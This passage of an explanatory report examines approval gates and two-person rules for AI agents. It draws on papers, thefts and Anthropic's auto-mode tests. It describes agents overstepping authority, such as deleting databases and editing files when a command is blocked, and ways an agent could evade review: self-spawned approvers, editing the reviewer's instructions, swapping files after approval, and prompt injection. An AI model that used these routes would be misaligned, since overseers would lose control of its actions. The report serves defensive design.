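GitHub's exception also covers only the merge. Projects on GitHub often have workflows, which are automated jobs that test or publish code and may have access to secrets such as passwords. By default, workflows do not run on Copilot's changes until someone approves them. GitHub advises that person to inspect the changes first, especially any to the workflow files, but does not require the approver to be someone other than the requester. Teams can also let workflows run without approval. One user and one agent may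 therefore be able to run new code with the project's secrets before any colleague has seen it.

### Signers and the authority cut

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal way to count approvers. It describes a system of language-model agents using three separate structures. The communication graph records which agents can send messages to which others. The authorization structure lists, for each protected action, the sets of signers whose joint approval is enough. The execution graph records who can ask a tool to carry out the action, and whether the tool checks the approval first.

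An agent's role in one structure gives it no rights in the others. Passing on the message "this expense is approved" does not make an agent an approver, and being able to request a payment does not allow it to authorize one. Kiro could reportedly both request and authorize the deletion, because the role it borrowed from the engineer let it make the request without needing anyone else's approval.

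The signers are what the paper calls principals, meaning independent holders of credentials. A principal can be a person or a service, and several agents that use one credential make up only one principal. Let Qₓ be the collection of sufficient sets for an action x, and let S be the set of distinct principals who have signed. The tool carries out the action only if the signatures are authentic and recent, match the exact action requested, and include at least one complete set Q from Qₓ. Two signatures by the same principal count once. The authority cut is the size of the smallest sufficient set,

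κ(x) = min |Q|, taken over all Q in Qₓ.

Under the paper's assumptions, this is the smallest number of principals that an attacker must compromise to get valid approval for a false claim.

The paper's example is a $100 reimbursement that the company's records do not show as approved. Suppose A, B and C may sign for expenses. If one signature is enough, the sufficient sets are {A}, {B} and {C}, and the authority cut is 1. An attacker who has stolen A's signing key can sign the statement that the expense is approved. If the paying agent then requests the payment, the tool finds a valid signature and pays.

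Under a two-of-three rule, the sufficient sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, so the cut is 2. An attacker who has only A's key can't get the money by submitting A's signature repeatedly, but one who also has B's key can. A rule that always requires A and B also has a cut of 2. It leaves the attacker only one pair of keys to aim for instead of three, but payments stop whenever A or B is away. The cut is the size of the smallest successful attack, so it doesn't measure how many ways there are to carry one out or how likely someone is to do so.

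Zhu and colleagues state the assumptions on which the number depends:

- Each principal controls its own credential, and nobody can forge or share one.
- Honest principals do not sign false claims that lack support.
- A compromised principal can sign any well-formed false claim.
- The software that verifies signatures cannot look up the truth for itself.

To be effective, the gate must also cover every route to the action. PocketOS had no gate on the route its agent took. At Stryker, if the press account is right, two administrator accounts no longer meant two independent holders.

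The condition that signers be honest is probably the hardest to meet in an office. A manager who signs without opening the ledger can approve an unsupported claim even if nobody has stolen the manager's key. If that manager is B, an attacker who has A's key can defeat the two-of-three rule without stealing a second key.

Zhu and colleagues studied how agents behave under such rules using pairs of simulated tasks. The agent saw the same claim in both versions of a task, but the claim was true in one and false in the other. In one experiment, they tested four models on false claims with invalid approvals. Llama 4 Maverick requested the protected action in 54.2% of these cases and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool carried out none of the requests. This result was guaranteed because the researchers had programmed the tool to reject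 invalid approvals, but it shows why the check belongs outside the agent, where it blocks these requests no matter how often a model makes them.

A valid signature proves who agreed to a claim, but the claim can still be false. In an experiment with Llama on 80 tasks, no false claim led to the protected action when too few signers were compromised to satisfy the signing rule. When enough were compromised, every false claim did, whether the rule required one signer, two named signers or any two of three.

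The 100% figure comes from Llama, an obliging model and the only one to pass the preliminary checks. Those checks partly tested whether a model behaved as the experiment expected, and the paper acknowledges that this excluded more cautious models. In an earlier experiment with two compromised signers under a two-of-three rule, Claude requested the action for 3.3% of false claims. But it acted on only 0.8% of true claims under the same rule, so its caution would also have stopped nearly all legitimate reimbursements.

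The authors suggest combining signatures with an independent check of the facts, though they did not test the combination. In the example, the payment tool could look up the expense in the company's ledger and block the payment if the ledger showed no approval, however many people had signed. Where a reliable record exists, checking it is a better use of effort than adding a third signer. There may be no record of whether anyone still needs an old database, for example, so somebody has to find out.

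### Agents that approve one another

The Five Eyes agencies propose that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions. This again raises the question of who counts as a second party, now with agents as both requester and approver. An agent that can start other agents can produce as many approvals as it needs. For example, it can start a second agent, give it a summary of a planned deletion and ask for a verdict. If the gate counts that verdict, the first agent has in effect approved its own request, since it chose the reviewer, wrote the reviewer's instructions and supplied all the evidence.

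A company can accidentally create a weaker version of the same problem by giving the same key to the agent that proposes changes and the agent that reviews them. The gate then can't distinguish their signatures. Separate keys don't help if both agents can read both keys, because either agent can sign as the other. In the terms of Zhu and colleagues, the credentials are not independently controlled, and the authority cut overstates the protection.

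The two agents may also have the same operator, meaning the person who can change their instructions. The paper assumes no shared control, but its formula can account for it if we count the different operators in each sufficient set instead of the signers. Suppose agents A, B and C approve under a two-of-three rule, and one engineer operates both A and B. Counting signers gives an authority cut of 2, but the real cut is 1, because the engineer, or anyone who takes over the engineer's account, can obtain approvals from both A and B.

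The company could drop {A, B} from the list and accept only {A, C} or {B, C}. That restores a cut of 2, but C must approve everything, so all approvals stop when C is out of service. Giving A, B and C three different operators solves both problems, provided no single administrator can log in as all three.

Shared instructions can connect two agents even when their operators and keys are separate. GitHub sells an automated reviewer, Copilot code review, alongside its coding agent. In August 2026, it extended the reviewer's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent (GitHub, 2026). Five days later, it gave administrators the option to let the reviewer's approvals count toward a project's required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and new commits cancel an approval. The announcement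 does not specify whether the reviewer may approve changes that Copilot's own agent wrote. If it may, a user in a project that requires one approval could assign a task and have the result merged without another person reading it.

The reviewer also takes guidance from instruction files stored with the code, where a team can describe its standards and the areas that need closer scrutiny. According to GitHub, it reads these files from the branch with the proposed changes, so that teams can try out new instructions before merging them. A coding agent could therefore edit the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request it submits for approval. An administrator can choose which file paths Copilot may approve, and excluding the instruction files should leave changes to them for a human to approve. It would be safer still for the reviewer to read its instructions from the main version, which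 the author cannot change without approval.

An agent can also give too much weight to another agent's credentials. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues presented claims either unsigned or with an authenticated signature from a party with delegated authority. The signature made Claude 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose the protected action when the claim was false, and the increase was about the same when the claim was true. Claude had no way to tell true claims from false ones, and the signature made it more willing to act without helping it distinguish them. But in another experiment, where claims came with a verified identity without authority to approve, Nemotron stopped choosing the action altogether, while Claude and Llama did not change their behaviour on false claims. A reviewing agent therefore needs its own access to the records, and its operator should test how it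 responds to false signed claims.

Two agents count as two parties only if each has its own identity and a signing key that the other cannot read or use. Neither should be able to create, instruct or reconfigure the other, and a different person should control each agent's settings. The gate needs a record of who operates each agent and who started the current task, so it can reject a second approval that traces back to the same person. Even then, two agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes. A company can test a proposed pair by looking for any single person, key, file or service whose takeover would give an attacker both approvals. If it finds one, the gate should count the pair as one party.

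## Tying an approval to the exact action that runs

Even independent approvers with separate keys can authorize an action they didn't intend if their screens show a different action from the one they sign, or if someone changes the action after they sign.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded up to then. The money was in a cold wallet, which stores cryptocurrency offline, and moving it required signatures from at least three people, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) counts valid signatures from three of six signers. The thieves did not need to steal any signer's key, even though the wallet had what Zhu and colleagues would call an authority cut of three.

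The signers reviewed transactions on a web page supplied by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The thieves compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the page's code in a way that affected only Bybit. When the signers opened what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, the page sent their signing devices a different transaction, which gave the thieves control of the cold wallet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said all the signers saw "the correct address and the URL", according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*.

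A signing device holds the key and usually has a small screen, so signers could have spotted the swap there. But the transaction data was hard to read, and Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers approved it without checking carefully, a habit known as blind signing. One field did show an unusual type of operation, but Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of that type in January, so a signer who noticed the field might still have approved the transaction.

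The three signers relied on one web page, so they gave no more protection than a single signer against an attacker who controlled that page. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends checking each transaction a second time with separate software on a separate computer. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that permits only ordinary transfers, because a device can display those in plain language. Similarly, someone approving an AI agent's actions can understand "delete this database" much more easily than a program the agent has written to tidy up an account.

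### Two conditions for an approval

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect against a compromised agent. The agent must be unable to produce the approval itself, and the approval must be bound to exactly the action that runs. The second condition, effect binding, has a precedent in European payment law. When a customer confirms a remote payment with a code, the bank must link the code to the amount and the payee, show both to the customer, and reject the code if either changes.

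Binding does not help if the approver agrees to the wrong action. In the Bybit theft, the signatures were valid for the thieves' transaction. Effect binding therefore needs trusted rendering, in which software outside the agent's control builds the approver's display from the action itself.

### Proposing and holding the action

Suppose the agent from the opening case wants to delete the database with the uninformative name. If it asks for permission to "clean up unused databases" and the engineer agrees, the agent still decides which databases are unused. The engineer has approved only a goal, so no later check can establish whether the approval covers a particular deletion.

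A typed request avoids this because the gate does not have to interpret free text. It is a tool call with an operation from a closed list and details in fixed fields. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that refuses any request with an unrecognized field, since such a field could add a second recipient to a payment.

The gate then stores the request and gives the agent only a reference number. It also computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes. If a is the request written in a standard form and H is the function that produces fingerprints, then

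h = H(a).

Without a standard form, two copies of the same request with their fields in a different order would have different digests. The gate holds the request at this point so that the deletion can't run before the engineer has read about it.

### Showing the approver the effects

Many products let the agent describe its own request. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent adds a hidden copy to another address and leaves that copy out of its otherwise accurate description. The researchers tested 15 language models as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, but refused it when they saw a card that the gateway had built from the request, with both recipients in the title.

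Across 23 such attacks, the models caught 30% when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the trusted card. The card also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none for the description. Of those 103 refusals, 88 objected to the dummy text used for message bodies, which was a flaw in the test. Without them, the rate would be about 2%. Still, a card that reveals more gives an approver more to object to, so its designers need to show contents in the form a user expects.

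A larger experiment used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants malicious instructions in an agent's tasks. The agent claimed to be doing what the user wanted while it requested the planted action. A simulated approver compared the display with the user's task. The attack succeeded in 54% of 609 pairings when the agent wrote the display and in 3% when the gateway wrote it. All the attacks that succeeded with the gateway's display used actions that the policy allowed without approval.

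The benefit disappeared when the simulated approver believed whatever the agent wrote. The card included the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted, and this approver let through 54% of attacks with either display. Removing the box reduced that to 5%. The 15 language models did about equally well with or without the box. No people took part, so it is unknown how carefully a human would read the card. Still, leaving the explanation out seems the safer default where the request is clear without it.

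Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, apply trusted rendering to web browsers that an agent operates. In one of their examples, a button labelled "Save draft" transfers money. A confirmation message that repeats the label would look harmless, so their card reads the form behind the button and displays the transfer, the recipient and the amount, with a warning that the user never named this recipient. The abstract reports that attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it, while the agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. The benchmark has only 24 scenarios and uses a simulated approver, so the lack of successful attacks is weaker evidence for the card than it appears.

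A display may show the whole request and still omit important effects, such as the loss of last night's orders. To show these effects, the display software must look up when anyone last wrote to the database, which applications use it, and whether backups would survive.

An approval may also need to take earlier actions into account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a problem that approvers cannot detect by reviewing actions one at a time. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into an empty folder and later ask to make that folder public. Each step could be acceptable alone. The paper proposes tracking where data came from and showing the approver the combined result of the pending action and the earlier ones.

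### Signing, and what silence means

If the engineer approves by typing "yes" in a chat that the agent can also write to, a compromised agent can type it too. A one-time code from a phone is harder to fake, but it does not identify the action, so the agent could spend it on another one. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the approver's phone signs a value computed from the digest. In simplified form, this is

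c = H(h, i, n),

where i is the reference number of this approval and n is a random number that the gate never uses again. Anyone with the approver's public key can check the signature, and it is valid for no other request. The gate must separately check that this person may sign for this action.

The researchers used an automated prover to check the design, and the proof that only approved actions run depends on three assumptions:

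- The approver decides from the trusted part of the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- Nobody but the owner of the phone can register the first signing key.
- The web page that displays the card is honest.

The prover found an attack when any of these assumptions was dropped. The third is the one that failed at Bybit. The phone signs the value without displaying what it stands for, so whoever controls the gateway's page could show a card for one request and collect a signature for another. An intruder at the gateway could do this, although the agent cannot.

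Signing on a phone made no measurable difference compared with signing on a trusted display on the agent's own computer, except in one type of attack where the two versions offered different options. This was predictable because none of the experiments compromised that display. A separate device is worth having if an attacker might take over the agent's computer, or if the company will later need to prove who approved what.

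The gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. The engineer in the opening case may well be asleep at three in the morning. If the gate treats an hour of silence as consent, the database will be gone before anyone has looked at the request. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system in which an unanswered request counts as denied after a fixed time, and the record does not attribute the denial to any person.

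### Running the approved action, once

If an approved request waits before it runs, someone can alter it in the meantime. The executor, the software that carries out the action, can avoid running an altered request in two ways. It can run the copy that the gate stored and ignore anything the agent sends later, as the gateway by Kodathala and colleagues does. Or it can recompute the digest just before running the action and stop if the digest has changed.

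The second method works only if the digest covers everything that runs. Jing first computed it from the description of the action, not from the file containing the commands, so an agent could get approval and then replace the file. Two of seven such tests deleted a decoy file. After Jing bound the approval to the file's exact contents, none of the seven ran. In a wider set of 31 attempts to misuse an approval, having the executor recheck the file raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

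Developers can't assume that their tools tie an approval to the exact action that runs. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten frameworks for running agents and could test this binding in eight. In four of those eight, including LangGraph and Agno, another part of the system could change the action after it was approved. Developers can close several of these gaps, for instance by letting only a trusted service resume a paused agent.

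A matching digest proves that the request is the same, but the database may have changed. If the engineer approved the deletion because the database was empty, and an application has since started writing to it, running the approved request would destroy data. The executor should therefore also check the facts the approval depended on, such as the time of the last write.

Letting the agent use an approval twice is also dangerous. Suppose the engineer approves deleting a test database, and a week later the team builds a new one with the same identifier. The request to delete the new database would have the same digest, so the old approval, if still valid, would authorize it. In Jing's system, approvals were reusable at first, and the gate blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse them. It blocked all of them after approvals became single-use.

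Single-use approvals need precise rules about when they are used up. *AGATE* (2026) ties an approval to the exact request, the session, an expiry time and a number of remaining uses, and deducts a use before the action starts. Under *Agenra* (2026), an approval is used up even if the tool then fails. The engineer has to approve a deletion again if it times out, which is inconvenient, but the first command may have taken effect anyway. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) covers messages that an unreliable network delivers more than once. If the gate receives the same click three times, it must return the same authorization each time.

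The record that an approval has been used must also survive a restart. In five of the framework configurations that Kodathala and colleagues tested, restoring an earlier saved state erased that record, which let an approved action run again.

An expiry time limits the harm an unused approval can do. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026) reports that thieves took about 280 million dollars from Drift, a financial platform on the Solana blockchain, on 1 April 2026. According to the security firm BlockSec (2026), the attackers had used phishing or misleading requests to get two of the five members of Drift's security council to sign harmful transactions in advance. Signed transactions on Solana normally expire quickly, but these used a feature that kept them valid indefinitely, so the attackers could wait until they were ready. A short expiry would have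 forced them to act almost immediately, though it would not have stopped the council members from signing.

### Keeping the log complete

The log should contain the request, the decision, the approver and the result. An incomplete log makes later investigation harder, and if the gate checks it for used approvals, a missing entry could make a used approval look unused.

Jing found that log entries disappeared without warning when several programs wrote to the log at once. Two programs lost 9.66% of entries, and eight lost 31.32%. A lock that let only one program write at a time eliminated the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. That delay is small compared with the time a person needs to decide.

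### How much the gate stopped in Jing's tests

Jing, an independent researcher, built a system with most of these steps and compared it with simply telling a model to seek approval. For the comparison, Jing instructed three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each judged 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations (349 of 447 usable decisions). All five of a model's answers to a case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

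The 78.1% is best understood as the risk when no software makes the model wait for an answer when it asks for approval, because Jing's main figures treat each request as if the agent had then approved its own request. A model that asked for confirmation in a dangerous case, as instructed, therefore seems to count as having permitted the action. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on this measure, although it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls.

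*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios, once with a message that trusted the agent to work independently and once with a warning about the limits of its authority. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour in most categories of risk. But the average rate of unsafe runs across both versions was 47.1%, so a written warning is useful but can't replace a gate.

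Jing tested the gate itself on 313 cases. The cases were 54 ordinary tasks, 74 plainly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a forbidden operation past the gate in disguise, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Jing tested eight variants of the system, from direct execution with no checks to the full system. The main results use the 117 disguised operations that could run.

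| Variant | Disguised operations permitted | Ordinary tasks wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All approval checks, no sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full system, with sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A variant that accepted only typed requests permitted 22.2% of the disguised operations that could be put in that form. There were only 18 of these, so this is weak evidence that typed requests are safer.

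Much of the final improvement came from the sandbox rather than the approval system. The sandbox is an operating system feature that restricts which files a program may change, whether or not an action was approved. It stopped 27 of the 36 disguised operations that had passed every other check. A company that installed the approval system without the sandbox should expect results closer to 30.8%.

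Jing counts every request for approval as granted, so the 7.7% measures only fixed rules and a sandbox, and also leaves out whatever a real second party would have stopped. The same convention may make the full system's "false allow" rate of 23.0% look worse than it is, because some of the allowed operations may have been ones the gate would have sent to a person. That rate appears to refer to the 74 plainly dangerous operations.

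The 7.7% is also partly modelled, because for the full system Jing predicted what the sandbox would do instead of running all 313 cases in it. A check on the real sandbox gave a similar rate, with 5 of 66 usable attempts (7.6%) taking effect. But the model had also predicted five successes in the wider set of 94 attempts, and none of them was among the five that occurred, so the similar rates are poor support for the model. Running the same attempts with the sandbox on and off gives better evidence that it matters. In 45 of 88 valid pairs, the sandbox refused an attempt that went through without it, and the reverse never happened.

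All of this comes from one author working on one Windows computer. The paper has been submitted to the IEEE, an engineering society, but has not yet passed peer review. The tests still showed why such systems need trial runs with real commands. Jing found four faults in the implementation, none of them by reviewing the design. One fault made part of the gate fail on every request, and because each failure counted as a denial, the broken gate looked stricter.

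The 11.1% of ordinary tasks wrongly denied is 6 of 54, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. The first count was 11, but Jing removed five after finding that the model of the sandbox had treated reading a file as changing it. The gate approved the remaining six, but the sandbox blocked them because it allowed changes in fewer folders. Giving both the same list of folders should remove most of these denials, but the sandbox would no longer stop harmful changes in any folder added to its list.

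## How often human and automated approvers catch dangerous actions

The company will still lose its database if the engineer approves the deletion out of habit, even if the gate holds the right action, describes it accurately and applies the answer only to that action. The most direct evidence of how often people approve out of habit comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask a user for permission dozens of times a day.

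### Anthropic's tester study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired by a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Each tester worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. Partway through the session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the answer. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

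The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, in which a classifier (a language model that labels each action as acceptable or not) replaces the person. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Approval fatigue, which is declining attention in people who must approve many actions, could explain the difference. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The early figure is more troubling, since even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

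The study's participants had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs, losing a test environment wouldn't have hurt them, and they were there to finish a task. An engineer who will have to restore the database personally should do better than 13.6%, but the study can't show how much better.

The published results also omit false denials. An approver who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so a detection rate is of little use without the share of harmless commands the same approver refused. Anthropic measured that share for its classifier in a separate test but does not report it for the testers. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and released the results in the post announcing it as the new default. A gap of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss for that reason, but an independent repeat with engineers working on their own systems would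 be stronger evidence.

### Approval habits in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even a perfect approver would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

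The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Many rejections probably come from people who want a different design, so 39% doesn't measure how often they detect harm. Still, the rate suggests that people read and object when a request is infrequent, in plain language, and important to the outcome of their work. A company can give a second approver's requests all three features.

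Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 62% had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (commands typed directly to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information (some reports involved both problems). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains, which the user can't learn from that line however carefully they read it.

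*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or deadline pressure rather than growing trust. Products that learn from a user's past clicks which actions to allow automatically could therefore turn a tired user's habits into standing permissions. The paper suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

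Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, in which the users had a stake in the systems, unlike the participants in the tester study. The sample consisted of sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant at least 7 on a scale of 10, such as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

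These users chose their own mode, so the difference may come partly from differences between the users. People working on sensitive systems may prefer manual approval, and their mistakes would do more damage. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only. Ten harmful sessions are 5% of 200 flagged sessions but 2% of 500, so auto mode would look safer if the safety systems flagged more of its harmless sessions. The comparison supports the direction of the tester study's result, but it's weak evidence for the size of the effect.

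### Rare requests to a second person

All of these people were answering frequent prompts about their own tasks. Under a two-person rule, occasional, serious requests go to someone other than the person running the task. No published study appears to have measured how often such an approver catches a dangerous request from an AI agent.

The closest experiment is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They read plain descriptions instead of commands and faced only 18 prompts, more than a third of which were for overreaching actions.

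Their answers depended on the action. They blocked 12% of unrequested calls to the airport to confirm a flight, 65% of permanent deletions of an old work timesheet, and 79% of public posts about the user's travels. Not every approval was a mistake, since a user might welcome the call to the airport, but they also approved about a third of the permanent deletions, which nobody had requested.

In another group, a model allowed eight routine actions and sent participants only the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9%. Removing routine prompts did not make them stricter. But the groups were small, and the study took about 11 minutes on average, so neither group had much time to get tired.

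A third group set rules in advance for four types of action and mostly chose "ask me". Its members later approved 24 of 56 unrequested actions that they had said the assistant should never take. A fixed refusal is therefore safer than an approval request for actions that a company never wants.

Sending fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but it doesn't change what an approver expects to find. Suppose an engineer has received two deletion requests a month for two years, and all 48 were sound. The engineer has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, and may check it no more carefully than the testers checked their prompts. But the engineer also has time to look up the database and will share the blame if it is wrongly deleted. Which of these matters more is an open question.

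A company could measure its own approvers by planting dangerous requests that cannot run, but this takes patience. If approvers catch about 90% of them, estimating that rate to within five percentage points takes

n ≈ 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

planted requests. Ten approvers who each receive one a month would need about 14 months. Even a few would reveal an approver who never refuses anything.

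Some practitioners already exclude drastic actions from automated approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about satisfied customers, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In each case the reviewer is the agent's own user, so none of these practices is a two-person rule.

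### How an automated approver works

Auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains how it works. Suppose the company in the opening case uses auto mode. A user writes "cut our cloud bill", and the agent writes a command to delete the database with the uninformative name.

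Fixed rules first determine whether the command goes to the classifier. File reads and searches go ahead without review, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. So do edits to files inside the project, because the team can normally reverse them. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. The deletion therefore goes to the classifier.

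The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes everything else the agent wrote, so the agent can't argue that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion. The software also removes the results of earlier tool calls, which may contain planted instructions. Before the agent reads those results, a separate program scans them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to hijack the agent.

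Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went too far. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier then applies more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security or bypassing review. It must treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. If the user asked only to "cut our cloud bill" and the agent chose to delete a database, the classifier should block the deletion, even though it has no information that the database holds last night's orders. If the user had written "delete the databases we don't use", the classifier might treat that as consent and allow the mistaken deletion.

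The decision has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons before answering. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone would have refused 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut the refusals to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

Missing more dangerous actions in order to avoid false denials is reasonable for an agent that makes hundreds of calls a day, but it seems less reasonable for a two-person rule. If a gate receives 20 requests a month, refusing 8.5% of the sound ones means fewer than two false denials a month, which is worth accepting to miss fewer dangerous actions. The number would probably be somewhat higher in practice, because drastic requests look more suspicious than ordinary traffic.

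When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode returns the decision to a person. If the agent is running without a user interface, the program stops instead.

The number of blocks triggers this hand-back, regardless of the stakes, so a single disastrous action that the classifier wrongly allows never reaches a person. The person who reviews a hand-back is also the agent's own user. By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, covering sending code or secrets outside. The classifier also now receives a few checked facts, such as whether the code's destination is public.

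Auto mode mainly checks whether the agent is doing what the user wants, and it offers much less protection against the user. *Ajar* (2026), a test of several defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the user had given the instruction. A company that wants protection from a careless or dishonest employee would need a reviewer that applies the company's rules regardless of what the employee asks for.

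A request can also match what the user wanted but have effects that nobody mentioned. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such requests that auto mode allowed. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database update also dropped three tables. A reviewer that received a short report of each command's effects blocked both. For the database update, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Reviews with these reports took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without them. Two chosen examples are little evidence of how often this happens, but they support giving an automated approver evidence about effects, much as Kodathala and colleagues gave approvers a trusted card.

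### Why the published miss rates differ

The 17% miss rate in Anthropic's March account comes from 52 real actions in which the agent went further than an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that were discovered afterwards, so it omits harmful actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as consent to overwrite the project's history.

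Anthropic's classifier missed a smaller share, 5.7%, of 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data. Uploading passwords to an unfamiliar address is suspicious whatever the user has said, so the classifier has less need to interpret the user's instructions.

In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the British AI safety company Apollo Research announced a pilot campaign against the classifier. According to Anthropic, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and passed on the ones that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% slightly understates the miss rate on new attacks,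 because it includes the attacks that Anthropic had used to make the improvements.

The 81% comes from an independent stress test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine technical work that made the user's goal clear but deliberately left the exact target, scope or risk unclear. The tasks were cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files, according to Machine Heart's summary of the paper, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The agent took 253 actions that changed something. According to the summary, 142 of these went beyond what the user had authorized, and auto mode allowed 115 of them.

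Much of that failure came from actions the classifier never examined. When the expected command was unavailable, the agent often edited a project file to get the same result, and auto mode does not review such edits. The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions were edits of this kind. The classifier examined the other 64 and allowed them, so it missed 70.3% of the 91 unauthorized actions it examined. It also refused 31.9% of the legitimate actions it examined, so making it stricter would not have solved the problem.

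| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or unauthorized actions | Missed | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions | 52 actions that went too far | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, artificial cases | 1,000 attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Apollo Research, attacks | Attacks inserted into real sessions | 12%, then 7% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, tester study | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
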